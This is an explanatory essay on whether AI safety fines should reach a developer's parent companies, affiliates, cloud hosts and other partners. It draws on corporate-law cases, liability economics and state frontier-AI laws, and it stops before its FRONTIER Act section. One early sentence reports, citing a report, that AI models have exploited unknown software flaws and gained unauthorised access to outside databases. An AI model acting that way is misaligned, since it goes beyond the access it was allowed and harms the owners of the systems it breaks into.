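# Extending regulatory penalties to affiliates, subsidiaries and partners of AI developers

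## What a regulatory penalty is, whom it binds, and how it can reach further

A regulatory penalty is a sum that a company owes to the state for breaking a rule. AI regulations usually place safety duties on the developer, the company that trains the AI model, so the developer also owes the penalty. But most developers have ties to other companies. Some have a wealthy owner or belong to a corporate group, and many rent computing power from a cloud company, sell through distributors and hire outside specialists to test their models. Extending a penalty means making one of those other companies pay it as well. American lawyers have argued since at least the 1920s about when one company should be held responsible for another, but the question is new for AI.

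Suppose an AI developer has sixty employees and $3 million in the bank. A parent company with revenue of $40 billion a year owns 90% of the developer's shares and sends it money each month to cover wages. A cloud company larger than the parent owns the other 10% and hosts the developer's models in its data centres. The parent also owns a sister company that sells an office assistant running on those models. As the law requires, the developer has published a safety plan. The plan promises that an outside contractor will test every new model and that the developer will not release any model that can break into computer networks unaided. The contractor finds that the next model can do this, and the developer releases it anyway.

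That is a safety breach, meaning a failure to meet a legal safety duty, whether or not harm follows. The danger is real, because models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of the 2025 law known as SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework owes up to $1 million per violation. A New York bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, would charge up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. At $1 million a day, thirty days on the market would cost the developer $30 million, ten times what it has in the bank.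 Lawyers call such a debtor judgment-proof. The parent and the cloud company could each easily pay, but the regulator cannot simply charge them instead.

### Penalties, damages and criminal liability

In *Kokesh v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what makes a payment a penalty. Charles Kokesh owned two investment-adviser firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. securities regulator, accused him of taking $34.9 million from four companies the firms advised. After a jury found that he had broken securities laws, the SEC asked the trial court to make him hand over the money, a remedy called disgorgement that is measured by the wrongdoer's gain. Federal law gives the government five years to sue for a penalty, and $29.9 million of the total came from older violations, so the justices had to decide whether disgorgement was a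 penalty.

In *Kokesh*, the justices used two tests from an 1892 case. They asked whether the wrong was against the public or an individual, and whether the payment was meant to punish and deter or to compensate the victim. Disgorgement was a penalty on both tests. The SEC sues on the public's behalf, whether or not the victims support it. Courts order disgorgement mainly to deter, and no statute obliges them to pass the money on to the victims. The justices contrasted an older case in which a playwright had sued under a copyright statute that set damages of at least $100 for the first unlawful performance and $50 for each later one. Those damages were not a penalty, even though the statute set the amounts, because the wrong was against the playwright and the whole sum went to him. The ruling in *Kokesh* concerned a single time limit, and the justices accepted that one sanction can serve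 several purposes, but the two tests still work for most cases.

The developer's $30 million fine is separate from anything a victim might claim. The developer owes it to the state even if the model never harms anyone. If an intruder uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital may sue for damages, but it will normally have to show that the developer's wrongdoing caused its loss, and any damages go to the hospital. A rule meant to give the hospital a defendant who can pay may not suit a fine, which is meant to punish and deter.

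Criminal liability also punishes a wrong against the public, but the prosecutor must prove the offence to a higher standard (beyond reasonable doubt, in American and English courts), and a conviction carries a stigma and, for individuals, possibly prison. Countries draw the line between criminal and regulatory fines in different places. In Denmark, according to activeMind.legal, the data-protection authority recommended fining the retailer ILVA under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the public prosecutor then sought the fine in a criminal case. In most EU countries, the authority would have imposed the fine itself.

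### Separate companies and limited liability

A penalty binds the person who broke the rule, and in law each company is a separate person with its own property, contracts and debts. The House of Lords settled this point in English law in 1896, in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*. Aron Salomon had turned his boot business into a company and held nearly all of its shares. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. Lord Halsbury thought the important question, perhaps the only one, was whether the company legally existed. The Lords decided that it did, and that Salomon did not owe its debts.

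Under limited liability, someone who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100 (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985, *Limited Liability and the Corporation*). A parent company that has put $50 million into an AI developer's shares can therefore lose at most $50 million on them.

Easterbrook and Fischel, two Chicago law scholars, give six reasons for limited liability. Shareholders can lose only their stake, so they need not watch the managers as closely. They also need not care how rich the other shareholders are, as they would if a large judgment could fall on whoever was able to pay it. Shares are easy to sell, so an outsider can buy up a badly run company and replace its managers. A share is worth the same to rich and poor buyers, so it has a single market price that ordinary investors can rely on without doing their own research. Investors can spread their money over many companies, whereas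 under unlimited liability each new holding would put all their wealth at risk again. Managers whose shareholders have spread their money can take on projects that may well fail but are worth the risk, such as new products.

The cost of limited liability falls on people who never agreed to bear it. A bank that lends to a thinly funded company can charge more interest, but an accident victim had no chance to bargain. Easterbrook and Fischel call such victims involuntary creditors. A state owed an unpaid fine is closer to the accident victim than to the bank, since it did not charge in advance for the risk of not being paid.

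Most of the six reasons also lose force where the shareholder is a company. If creditors can reach the parent's assets, the parent's own shareholders can still lose no more than they paid for their shares, and they can trade and spread their holdings as before. Easterbrook and Fischel do not conclude that parents should always pay. If courts made a taxi fleet owner liable for every cab's accidents, for example, but not someone who owned a single cab through a company, the single-cab companies would have lower costs. They would take business from larger firms, which are more likely to carry good insurance. Easterbrook and Fischel left open how much harm limited liability does overall, because in 1985 nobody had the data to measure it.

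### The American default: *United States v. Bestfoods*

The leading American case on parents and subsidiaries is *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1998. The facts here come from the opinion on FindLaw. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. It kept the plant's managers and gave several of them posts at CPC as well. The plant continued to pollute. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, the buyer went bankrupt in 1977, and state officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. The clean-up cost tens of millions of dollars. In 1989, when the subsidiary was defunct but CPC was still in business, the federal government sued under the Superfund law of 1980, which makes those who own or operate a polluting site pay for the clean-up.

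The trial judge held CPC liable, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's board and filled senior posts there with its own officials. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. A parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns and supervises the subsidiary. Directors who sit on both boards can represent each company separately, and courts presume that they represent the subsidiary, not the parent, when they act for the subsidiary.

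That left two routes to the parent, which Cannon and Michaels (2003) call derivative and direct in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*. Derivative liability holds the parent liable for what the subsidiary did. It requires a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between the two companies. A court may do so when someone has misused the corporate form for wrongful ends, above all fraud. Easterbrook and Fischel find more order in piercing than its reputation as "rare, severe, and unprincipled" suggests. By their reading, courts mostly pierce the veil of companies that have few owners or a corporate parent, and do so more readily for accident victims than for lenders. Too little capital in the company also counts against its owners.

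Under direct liability, a parent answers for its own acts. The Superfund law covers any person who operates a polluting plant, and a parent can operate one through its own people. The trial judge should therefore have asked whether CPC ran the plant, but asked whether it ran the subsidiary. A parent may monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. It risks liability when its agent acts at the plant in ways that are "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, G.R.D. Williams, had no post at the subsidiary, yet the trial judge found that he had issued directives on how it should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this enough to raise the question of CPC's direct liability, and sent the case back to the lower courts to decide it.

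By the same reasoning, a parent that approves the developer's budget and tells all its subsidiaries to have a safety policy is acting as parents normally do. If the parent's head of products, who holds no post at the developer, reads the contractor's finding and orders the release, the parent is in something like CPC's position. The comparison is loose because *Bestfoods* concerned clean-up costs, and the direct route to liability depended on the word "operate" in a statute that covered any person. California's section fines "a large frontier developer", so a court may have no similar word to rely on. The justices also had to decide a question that the Superfund law left open, since it did not mention the corporate veil, whereas a legislature that wants parents to pay can write that into the statute.

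### Affiliates and partners

Control separates the companies in the developer's group from those that only do business with it. A parent is a company that controls another, which is called its subsidiary. In the invented case, the developer is a subsidiary of the $40 billion company, and the seller of the office assistant is the developer's sister company because the same parent controls both. If the developer set up a company to handle European sales, that company would be the developer's subsidiary. All of these companies are the developer's affiliates, because a company's affiliates are those that it controls, those that control it and those that share a controller with it. This is in substance the definition in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

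The cloud company and the testing contractor are partners, as are distributors and minority investors. A partner has a contract with the developer or a minority stake in it, but is outside its corporate group. The cloud company's 10% stake does not make it an affiliate unless the stake gives it control. Veil piercing would not help a regulator reach the contractor, which owns no shares in the developer.

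### Measure and reach

The measure of a penalty is how large it can be, including whose revenue is used to calculate it. Its reach is the set of persons legally required to pay it. A corporate group often does not pay a fine based on "group revenue", though news reports can give the impression that it does.

In the Danish ILVA case, the parent company's revenue raised the maximum fine for its subsidiary, but the parent itself owed nothing. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, describes ILVA as a furniture retailer and a subsidiary of the Lars Larsen Group. The prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €201,000), based on the whole group's turnover, and the court imposed 100,000 kroner. The High Court of Western Denmark then asked the EU's Court of Justice whose turnover counts. The Court answered in February 2025 that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking",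 a competition-law term that can cover an entire group. The fine still falls on the company that broke the rule, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. Regulators must also consider the subsidiary's own "material economic capacity" when they judge whether the fine is proportionate, according to Newman (2025), in *GDPR fines must factor in a company's 'economic capacity'*.

Suppose that an AI law capped fines at 1 per cent of annual turnover, and that the developer had sales of $50 million and its group had sales of $40 billion. The cap would be $500,000 if based on the developer's turnover and $400 million if based on the group's. But if only the developer were liable, the regulator would hold a claim for up to $400 million against a company with $3 million. If the fine instead stayed at $30 million and the parent were jointly and severally liable, the regulator could demand the whole sum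 from either company, so the state could collect the fine without increasing it.

Legislators can also count affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers a law's duties cover. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers whose revenue "together with" that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The parent's $40 billion would bring the small developer under those duties, but the penalty section would still name only the developer.

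### Four grounds for extending reach

A lawmaker or court that wants to bind a second company needs a reason for choosing it. There are four main possible reasons, and more than one may apply to the same company.

- Control: the second company pays because it directed the developer, or had the power to. The parent's head of products ordered the release over the contractor's finding.
- Knowing assistance: it pays because it helped with the breach while aware of it. Engineers at the cloud company had read the finding and put the model online for customers all the same.
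- Benefit: it pays because it gained from the breach. The sister company knew nothing of the test, but the early release let it sell its office assistant months ahead of its rivals.
- Evasion: it pays because someone arranged the companies so that the penalty would fall on an empty one. When the regulator opened an investigation, the parent moved the model and the staff to the sister company and left the developer with the fine.

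## Why the developer alone may be the wrong target

Control, knowing assistance, benefit and evasion are reasons for penalizing one company rather than another, but they don't explain why a lawmaker should look beyond the developer at all. The usual answer is economic and has four premises: the developer cannot pay a penalty that matches the risk it creates; some other company can pay; that company can influence how safely the developer works; and it will use that influence if it stands to lose money. The argument needs all four. A cloud host may have plenty of money but no say over how a developer tests its models, and a parent company that controls the testing may find it cheaper to accept the risk and pay the penalty.

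### A developer with too little to lose

A company that cannot pay for the harm it may cause has less reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard account of what economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell pointed out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, since either takes everything he has. Such a person takes too little care, and may also take up a dangerous activity that he would have avoided if he had to bear its whole cost. Shavell's example of such an activity is an electric utility with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions.

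In Shavell's model, the injurer chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost to him. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does a fixed amount of harm, L. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral injurer who is liable for any accident he causes, and whose assets, y, are less than L, minimizes x + p(x)y. More care reduces his expected losses by less than it reduces society's, so he takes too little, and below some level of assets he takes none.

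Suppose an AI model could do $10 billion of harm and its developer has $2 billion. By spending $40 million on testing and security, the developer could cut the chance of disaster this year from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce society's expected loss by 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, which is $10 million more than the precaution costs. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $10 million, and it would choose not to spend the $40 million. Only a developer with more than $8 billion would pay for the precaution out of self-interest.

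The form of liability affects the developer's incentive to take care. The developer in this example faces strict liability, so it pays for any disaster, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had skipped a precaution that the law expected. Buying the precaution would then remove the whole 1% risk of losing its assets, rather than half of it, and would be worth $20 million to the developer. That is still too little to persuade this developer, but the rule would persuade any developer with more than $4 billion in assets, compared with $8 billion under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule starts to produce the right level of care at lower assets than strict liability does. He assumed that care takes effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability produces more care if care costs money,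 though in this example the negligence rule still does better.

### Why fines differ from damages

The $10 billion in the example is compensation that victims could claim after a disaster. A regulatory fine is more like the negligence rule, because a developer that complies owes nothing. If the law requires the $40 million precaution and the regulator catches half of the developers that skip it, any fine above $80 million makes compliance cheaper. A developer with $2 billion can pay that many times over. If the regulator catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed $400 million. If it catches one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $4 billion, twice what the developer owns, so deterrence then depends on someone else's money.

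Actual fines for AI safety breaches are much smaller than this. The developer with $2 billion could easily pay SB 53's maximum of $1 million, and it would still skip a $40 million precaution even if the regulator caught it every time. Making its parent jointly liable for the same $1 million would not change this, because the fine would still be too small.

Extending penalties beyond the developer matters more when the developer is small, as in the hypothetical case. Three days of fines use up everything it has, and the other twenty-seven days cost it nothing. It then has no reason to withdraw the model unless someone who can still lose money tells it to.

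If a developer and its cloud host can both pay a fine, it makes little difference which of them the regulator fines, because they can shift the fine between them through the prices they charge. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) relies on this point, which economists call the Equivalence Principle. For example, a host that has to pay a developer's $1 million fine can add $1 million to the developer's bill. Naming the host in the statute changes the outcome mainly when the fine is larger than the developer can pay.

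Hiriart and Martimort also separate two purposes of extended liability, paying for the damage and giving companies a reason to prevent it. Only the second applies to a fine. If making a second company pay does not improve safety, it only moves money from that company to the treasury.

### What a liable parent or host can see

Shavell argues that extending liability to another company reduces risk to the extent that the company has assets of its own at stake and can control what the injurer does. A solvent parent that wholly owns the developer and reads its test reports meets both conditions. Once the parent is liable for the $8 billion that the developer cannot pay, a disaster costs the group the full $10 billion. The precaution then saves the group $50 million, so the parent orders it.

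A cloud host can influence the developer only through its contract. If the host is liable for the same $8 billion, it expects to lose $80 million a year when the developer is careless and $40 million when the developer is careful. If the host can tell the difference, perhaps from an outside tester's report, then in a competitive market it will charge a careful developer $40 million less than a careless one. Care also reduces the developer's own expected losses by $10 million, so the developer will take the precaution, which saves it $50 million in total and costs $40 million.

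If the host cannot check whether a developer is careful, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same price, so care is again worth only $10 million to the developer. The host expects carelessness and charges $80 million more for computing, and the chance of a disaster is still 1%.

Extending penalties to the host can even raise the risk of a disaster. The host cannot collect from a developer that a disaster has bankrupted, so it has to recover its $80 million in the years when nothing goes wrong, through a surcharge of about $81 million. A developer that owes this surcharge at the end of every good year has less to protect. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point was worth $10 million to it and is now worth about $9.6 million. If a cheaper precaution with the same effect on the risk cost $9.9 million, the developer would have bought it before the host became liable but would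 not buy it afterwards, making a disaster twice as likely.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism comes from the best-known warning against lender liability. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) modelled a company that might be judgment-proof, its lender and a possible victim, and found that making the lender liable could make accidents more frequent. As Hiriart and Martimort explain the model, the lender must break even because it competes with other lenders. It can recover what an accident would cost it only by demanding higher repayments when there is no accident, and those repayments weaken the borrower's incentive to be careful. Partial lender liability gave the best result in Pitchford's model, and a rule requiring the owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money was equally efficient.

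Several economists replied that the result depends on a weak lender. According to Hiriart and Martimort, Balkenborg showed in 2001 that extending liability regains some value when the lender has most of the bargaining power, and Lewis and Sappington showed the same when accidents can vary in size. Pitchford (2001), in a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, agreed that deep pockets and bargaining power reduce the perverse effect. edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* describes British research that reached a similar view of banking. Where banks compete hard, liability may raise interest rates, and banks should perhaps bear little of it. Where they do not, a liable bank may offer cheaper loans to borrowers that invest in care, so a high level of liability may be desirable.

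*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1994) examines how the effects of bank liability depend on what the bank knows about the borrower. The firm in the model has no money of its own, borrows in each of two periods, and can make an effort to reduce the chance of an accident it could not afford to pay for. If the bank can observe both the firm's profit and its effort but has no liability, it lends too readily and accepts too little care. Full liability corrects both problems. If the bank cannot observe the firm's profit, the firm keeps some of the money. The bank ignores that gain when it decides whether to lend, and if it is also fully liable, it lends too little.

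In the hardest case in Boyer and Laffont's paper, the bank sees the firm's profit but not its effort to prevent accidents. To induce any effort, the bank must let the firm keep money that it would lose in an accident. This is expensive for the bank, and if the bank also bears full liability, it abandons worthwhile projects too often and accepts low care too often in the projects it finances. Partial liability can lead the bank to the right decisions if the project is valuable enough. Otherwise, the liability needed to induce care would make the bank abandon the project, and the government would have to combine liability with a subsidy.

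Hiriart and Martimort model a firm with no money that runs a risky activity for a richer company, such as its parent, lender or customer. Neither the richer company nor the regulator can see how careful the firm is, but the regulator can fine the firm after an accident and reward it when there is none. Extending liability to the richer company would add nothing if the regulator could also dictate the contract between the two companies, but regulators seldom have the expertise or legal power to do that. The effect of extending liability therefore depends on which company dominates the bargaining.

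A dominant company tends to write a contract that is bad for safety. To be careful, a firm needs to earn more when things go well than when they go badly, and that extra money comes out of the dominant company's profit. In the model, the dominant company even pays the firm less in years without an accident. Liability gives the dominant company a reason to write a better contract. Over a middle range, care improves as the regulator can seize more wealth, and above that range the result is as good as if the regulator had written the contract itself.

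However, extending liability to a richer company has no value when the firm that runs the risk dominates the bargaining between them. If the law also rules out rewards, as a law built only on fines does, a fine large enough that the richer company has to contribute can reduce care, as Pitchford found. Several partners are harder to manage than one, because each tries to hold down what it pays the firm and ignores the effect on the others. As the number of partners grows, care falls, and the combined wealth that the regulator must be able to seize to correct this rises in proportion.

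For AI, these models most strongly support making a wealthy parent liable when it dictates terms to a thinly funded developer. They give little support for full liability on a cloud host that competes for the developer's business and cannot see the developer's safety work. They also suggest that a company's relationship with the developer matters more than its label, so an investor or host with real power over the developer would be treated more like a parent.

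### What happened when parents became safer from liability

Much of the evidence on whether a parent's liability changes its subsidiary's conduct comes from *Bestfoods*, a 1998 ruling that narrowed parents' liability for clean-up costs. Before the ruling, American appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as the operator of its subsidiary's plant. Some held a parent liable if it actually controlled the subsidiary, others if it merely had the power to do so, and the rest only if they could pierce the corporate veil. The ruling therefore gave parents much more protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere.

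Akey and Appel (2020) used that regional difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, later published in the *Journal of Finance*. They tracked 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003, using the toxic chemical reports that factories file with the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About half the plants were in regions where the ruling had changed the law. They compared these with plants elsewhere that had the same parent, and with plants that used the same chemicals, to see how the gap changed after 1998.

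In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution, the kind that the Superfund clean-up law mainly deals with, rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. The rise was about 17% at plants whose parent was publicly traded. Akey and Appel used a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the heaviest polluters, so these figures don't measure total tonnage. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, which makes it less likely that something else in those regions had made every factory dirtier.

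Akey and Appel found that the plants had cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to their production processes that reduce pollution, such as modified equipment. Higher production does not explain the extra pollution, because output and employment hardly moved. The increase came mostly from the less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent has the most to gain from limited liability, and from those whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. The subsidiaries' finances also deteriorated. The share with a credit score signalling a high risk of late payment, normally 4.3%, rose by about one percentage point, although the effect on closures was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

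Investors seem to have understood what parent companies stood to gain. Around the oral argument in *Bestfoods*, the shares of parents with more plants in the affected regions rose by roughly 0.8% to 1.5% more than those of other parents. The shares did not move on the day of the decision, perhaps because investors had already inferred the outcome from the justices' questions.

This evidence supports the premise that parent companies respond to liability, and it comes from real companies with a believable comparison group. But Akey and Appel measured what happened when courts took liability away. Imposing it on parents that have never had it might lead them to create new corporate structures as well as reduce pollution. Akey and Appel also acknowledge that the EPA may have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries near insolvency, which would have added to the effect. The parents they studied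 could appoint directors and approve spending, so the study is not evidence of whether a supplier or host would respond to liability in the same way.

The worry about new structures has some support. According to Akey and Appel, Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of very large liabilities encourages companies to split off dangerous stages of production. Hiriart and Martimort cite the same work to say that environmentally risky firms are often small because they keep assets out of reach of claims. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that toxic emissions tended to be 39% higher where a company's hierarchy had one more layer. This figure can't be read as the effect of a layer, because companies that expect to pollute may add layers for that reason, but it does suggest that a rule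 stopping at the subsidiary would miss a lot.

### The American experiment with lenders

Before *Bestfoods*, courts had already held some lenders liable for their borrowers' pollution. The Superfund law exempts a lender that holds an interest in a polluted site only as security and takes no part in managing it, but for a decade judges disagreed about what counted as management. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) traces the cases. In *Mirabile* (1985), the court held Mellon Bank liable because it had closely supervised the polluter's operations, but did not hold two other lenders liable. In 1986, a court held a Maryland bank liable because it had foreclosed on the property and owned it when the pollution was discovered. In *Fleet Factors* (1990), the court went further and held a lender liable because its part in the borrower's financial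 management gave it an "ability to influence" the business.

Judge Kravitch, who wrote the *Fleet Factors* opinion, rejected the idea that the ruling would frighten lenders away from polluting industries. She reasoned that creditors would investigate a borrower's waste systems before lending and price the risk into the loan, so borrowers would clean up to get better terms. Lenders in her account are like the host that can check in the example above. Banks were not reassured, and Boyer and Laffont describe alarm throughout the industry, in the United States and abroad. The EPA issued a rule in 1992 that gave lenders considerable protection. A court threw the rule out in 1994, but another ruling that year read lenders' exemption from liability more generously.

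The lawsuits also showed that the legal test discouraged supervision, because a bank that monitored its borrower closely risked becoming an "operator", while a bank that kept its distance did not. Boyer and Laffont object that the law imposes full liability on lenders involved in management and none on the rest. They see no reason to assume that the involved lenders are always the well-informed ones, in which case the distinction would make sense. Any AI law that makes partners answer for what they know would have the same problem, since some would then avoid learning about breaches.

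The evidence on lenders is much thinner than the evidence on parents, because court cases show what judges did and what bankers feared but not whether borrowers polluted less. The theory is more consistent. Boyer and Laffont compared their own model with Pitchford's and with one by Boyd and Ingberman, and found that partial extension of liability was better than full extension in all three. Liability may also help after an accident. In a model where banks cannot commit to future loans in advance, *Environmental Risks* finds that liable banks are more willing to refinance the firm.

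### Dearer capital, large groups and over-caution

Extended liability costs money before anything goes wrong. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, a study of lenders whose collateral carries clean-up costs, draws on Pitchford's model to argue that reducing lenders' liability makes capital cheaper, so increasing it should make capital more expensive. In AI, critics usually object that new developers would pay more for capital and computing, while large groups, which own their data centres and fund themselves, would pay nothing extra.

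The example shows that this is partly right. The table gives each company's expected yearly cost from the risk, in millions of dollars. The large group has its own computing and enough assets to pay the whole $10 billion.

| Company | Spending on care | Expected loss of its own | Host's surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $2 billion, liable alone | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Large integrated group | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
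| Developer with a liable host that can check care | 40 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Developer with a liable host that cannot | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If penalties are not extended to partners, the small developer is $70 million a year better off than the large group, because victims bear most of its risk. Easterbrook and Fischel saw the same advantage in the single-cab taxi company. Making the host liable puts the two on equal terms if the host can check how careful the developer is, but leaves the small developer $10 million worse off if it cannot. The complaint about concentration is therefore sound where partners cannot verify safety, but elsewhere it defends a subsidy to small developers.

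The same $10 million can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a model is worth $95 million a year to the developer and its customers before counting the risk. With proper care, the risk and the precaution together cost $90 million, so the model is worth having. If the host cannot check the developer's care, the cost is $100 million and the developer gives up the project. Boyer and Laffont warn about this over-caution, which partial liability eases. A host that can observe care does not need to be liable for the whole $8 billion, since anything above $6 billion is enough to make the developer buy the precaution.

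California has already had a version of this argument. SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect information on their customers and to be able to shut them down. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, a statement by the state's chamber of commerce, predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers, though it did not estimate how many, and that investment would move elsewhere, hurting start-ups among others. In his veto message, as CalChamber quotes it, Newsom instead objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were.

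Requiring every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets has a similar drawback. Shavell pointed out that such a rule shuts out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. His example is a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but is expected to cause about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who have less than that but would willingly pay the $100,000. The gap is wider in the AI developer example, where the expected harm is at most $100 million and the worst case is $10 billion.

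Compulsory insurance would let companies with few assets enter the market. They tend not to buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium covers losses they would never have to bear. For Shavell's man with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability, that share is 70%. The effect of forcing him to insure again depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions and reward them with a lower premium. Otherwise, a fully insured company has no reason to be careful, and will take less care than it would have with its own $30,000 at stake. Shavell (2005) reached the same view of both remedies nearly twenty years later in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Whether a parent company, a cloud host or an insurer covers the liability, someone has to be able to check the developer's work.

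### From polluting factories to AI

The finding about parent companies probably applies best to AI. The parents Akey and Appel studied cut spending on safety in their subsidiaries when they no longer had to pay for the consequences, and that response depends more on budgets and boards than on chemistry. The parent of a thinly funded AI developer makes the same kind of decision. But the size of the effect may not carry over. Cleaning up a Superfund site costs $43 million on average, according to Akey and Appel, and claims against some companies have run into billions. A parent that shared liability for a $1 million fine would have far less reason to change anything.

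Factories also release pollution every year and report how much, so regulators, parent companies and banks can monitor it. The harms that worry AI regulators most are rare or have not happened yet, and nobody knows whether a given precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Boyer and Laffont considered risks like these, which neither banks nor insurers can price sensibly. They thought that in some industries, assessing the risk would cost banks so much that outside financiers would withdraw. They advised governments either to clarify such risks or to give up on making banks fully liable. They also thought it unavoidable that companies would need permission before starting the activity and that a public fund would pay for accidents.

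## How AI safety laws treat a developer's affiliates and partners

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed AI safety laws, and none of them expressly makes a parent company pay its developer's fine. The three state laws count the parent's revenue only to decide how heavily to regulate the developer, so a parent's revenue can count even if the law gives the parent itself no duties or fines. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the U.S. government fine a developer's affiliates and some of its partners, but only for disobeying an emergency order.

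### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share much of their wording. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's legislature has since rewritten its RAISE Act in nearly the same terms. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law borrows heavily from the other two and adds a yearly independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, so regulators cannot yet enforce either.

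All three laws apply to frontier developers, defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers. Under SB 53, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue, and New York and Illinois use the same test.

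California's definition of an affiliate, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. None of the three definitions says what percentage of ownership counts as control, so a 30% investor who can appoint some of the directors could argue that it is an affiliate or that it is not.

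Counting affiliates' sales can expose a developer to penalties as well as add duties. In New York, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. Suppose the hypothetical developer has $50 million in sales and its parent has $40 billion. If only its own sales counted, the developer could break these rules without owing any of those penalties. Counting the parent's sales makes it a large developer, so it can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

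The Illinois law has the same two maximum penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that they apply to "a large frontier developer" and that only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

To collect the main penalties from an affiliate, a state would have to show that the affiliate is itself a developer. An affiliate might qualify, because the definition covers anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model. If the parent in the hypothetical case chose the training run, paid for it and gave the order to begin, it would find it hard to deny having initiated it. The parent would then have its own duties as a developer, much as CPC could have been an operator of its subsidiary's plant in *Bestfoods*. A parent that only approved the developer's annual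 budget would have a good argument that it had not initiated the training.

In the New York and Illinois laws, "person" covers individuals, companies and any "group of persons acting in concert". An attorney general could also argue, then, that a parent and a subsidiary that trained a model together are one such group, and so one developer. But if a corporate group already counted as one person, the legislators would not have needed to add affiliates' revenue to the developer's. Courts prefer not to read a statute in a way that makes some of its words redundant.

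One penalty in the New York State Legislature's text is not expressly limited to developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can fine "any person" $1,000 a day for developing, deploying or operating a model without a current statement. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the penalty could apply to a cloud host that serves the model to customers or a sister company that sells it. The better reading is probably narrower, since only large developers have to file. The provision also refers to a "large frontier model", which the act never defines. Even on the broader reading, a host would owe only $365,000 after a full year. Illinois also has daily penalties of up to $1,000 for disclosure failures, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit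 requirements*.

The New York statement must also disclose who owns the developer. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50% or more. The cloud company's 10% stake in the hypothetical developer would therefore be listed only if the parent were private. Owners face no penalty for being listed, but the list gives a regulator a starting point for proving control later.

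SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and Newsom vetoed, went further than SB 53 by including a clause on disregarding corporate formalities.

### The FRONTIER Act

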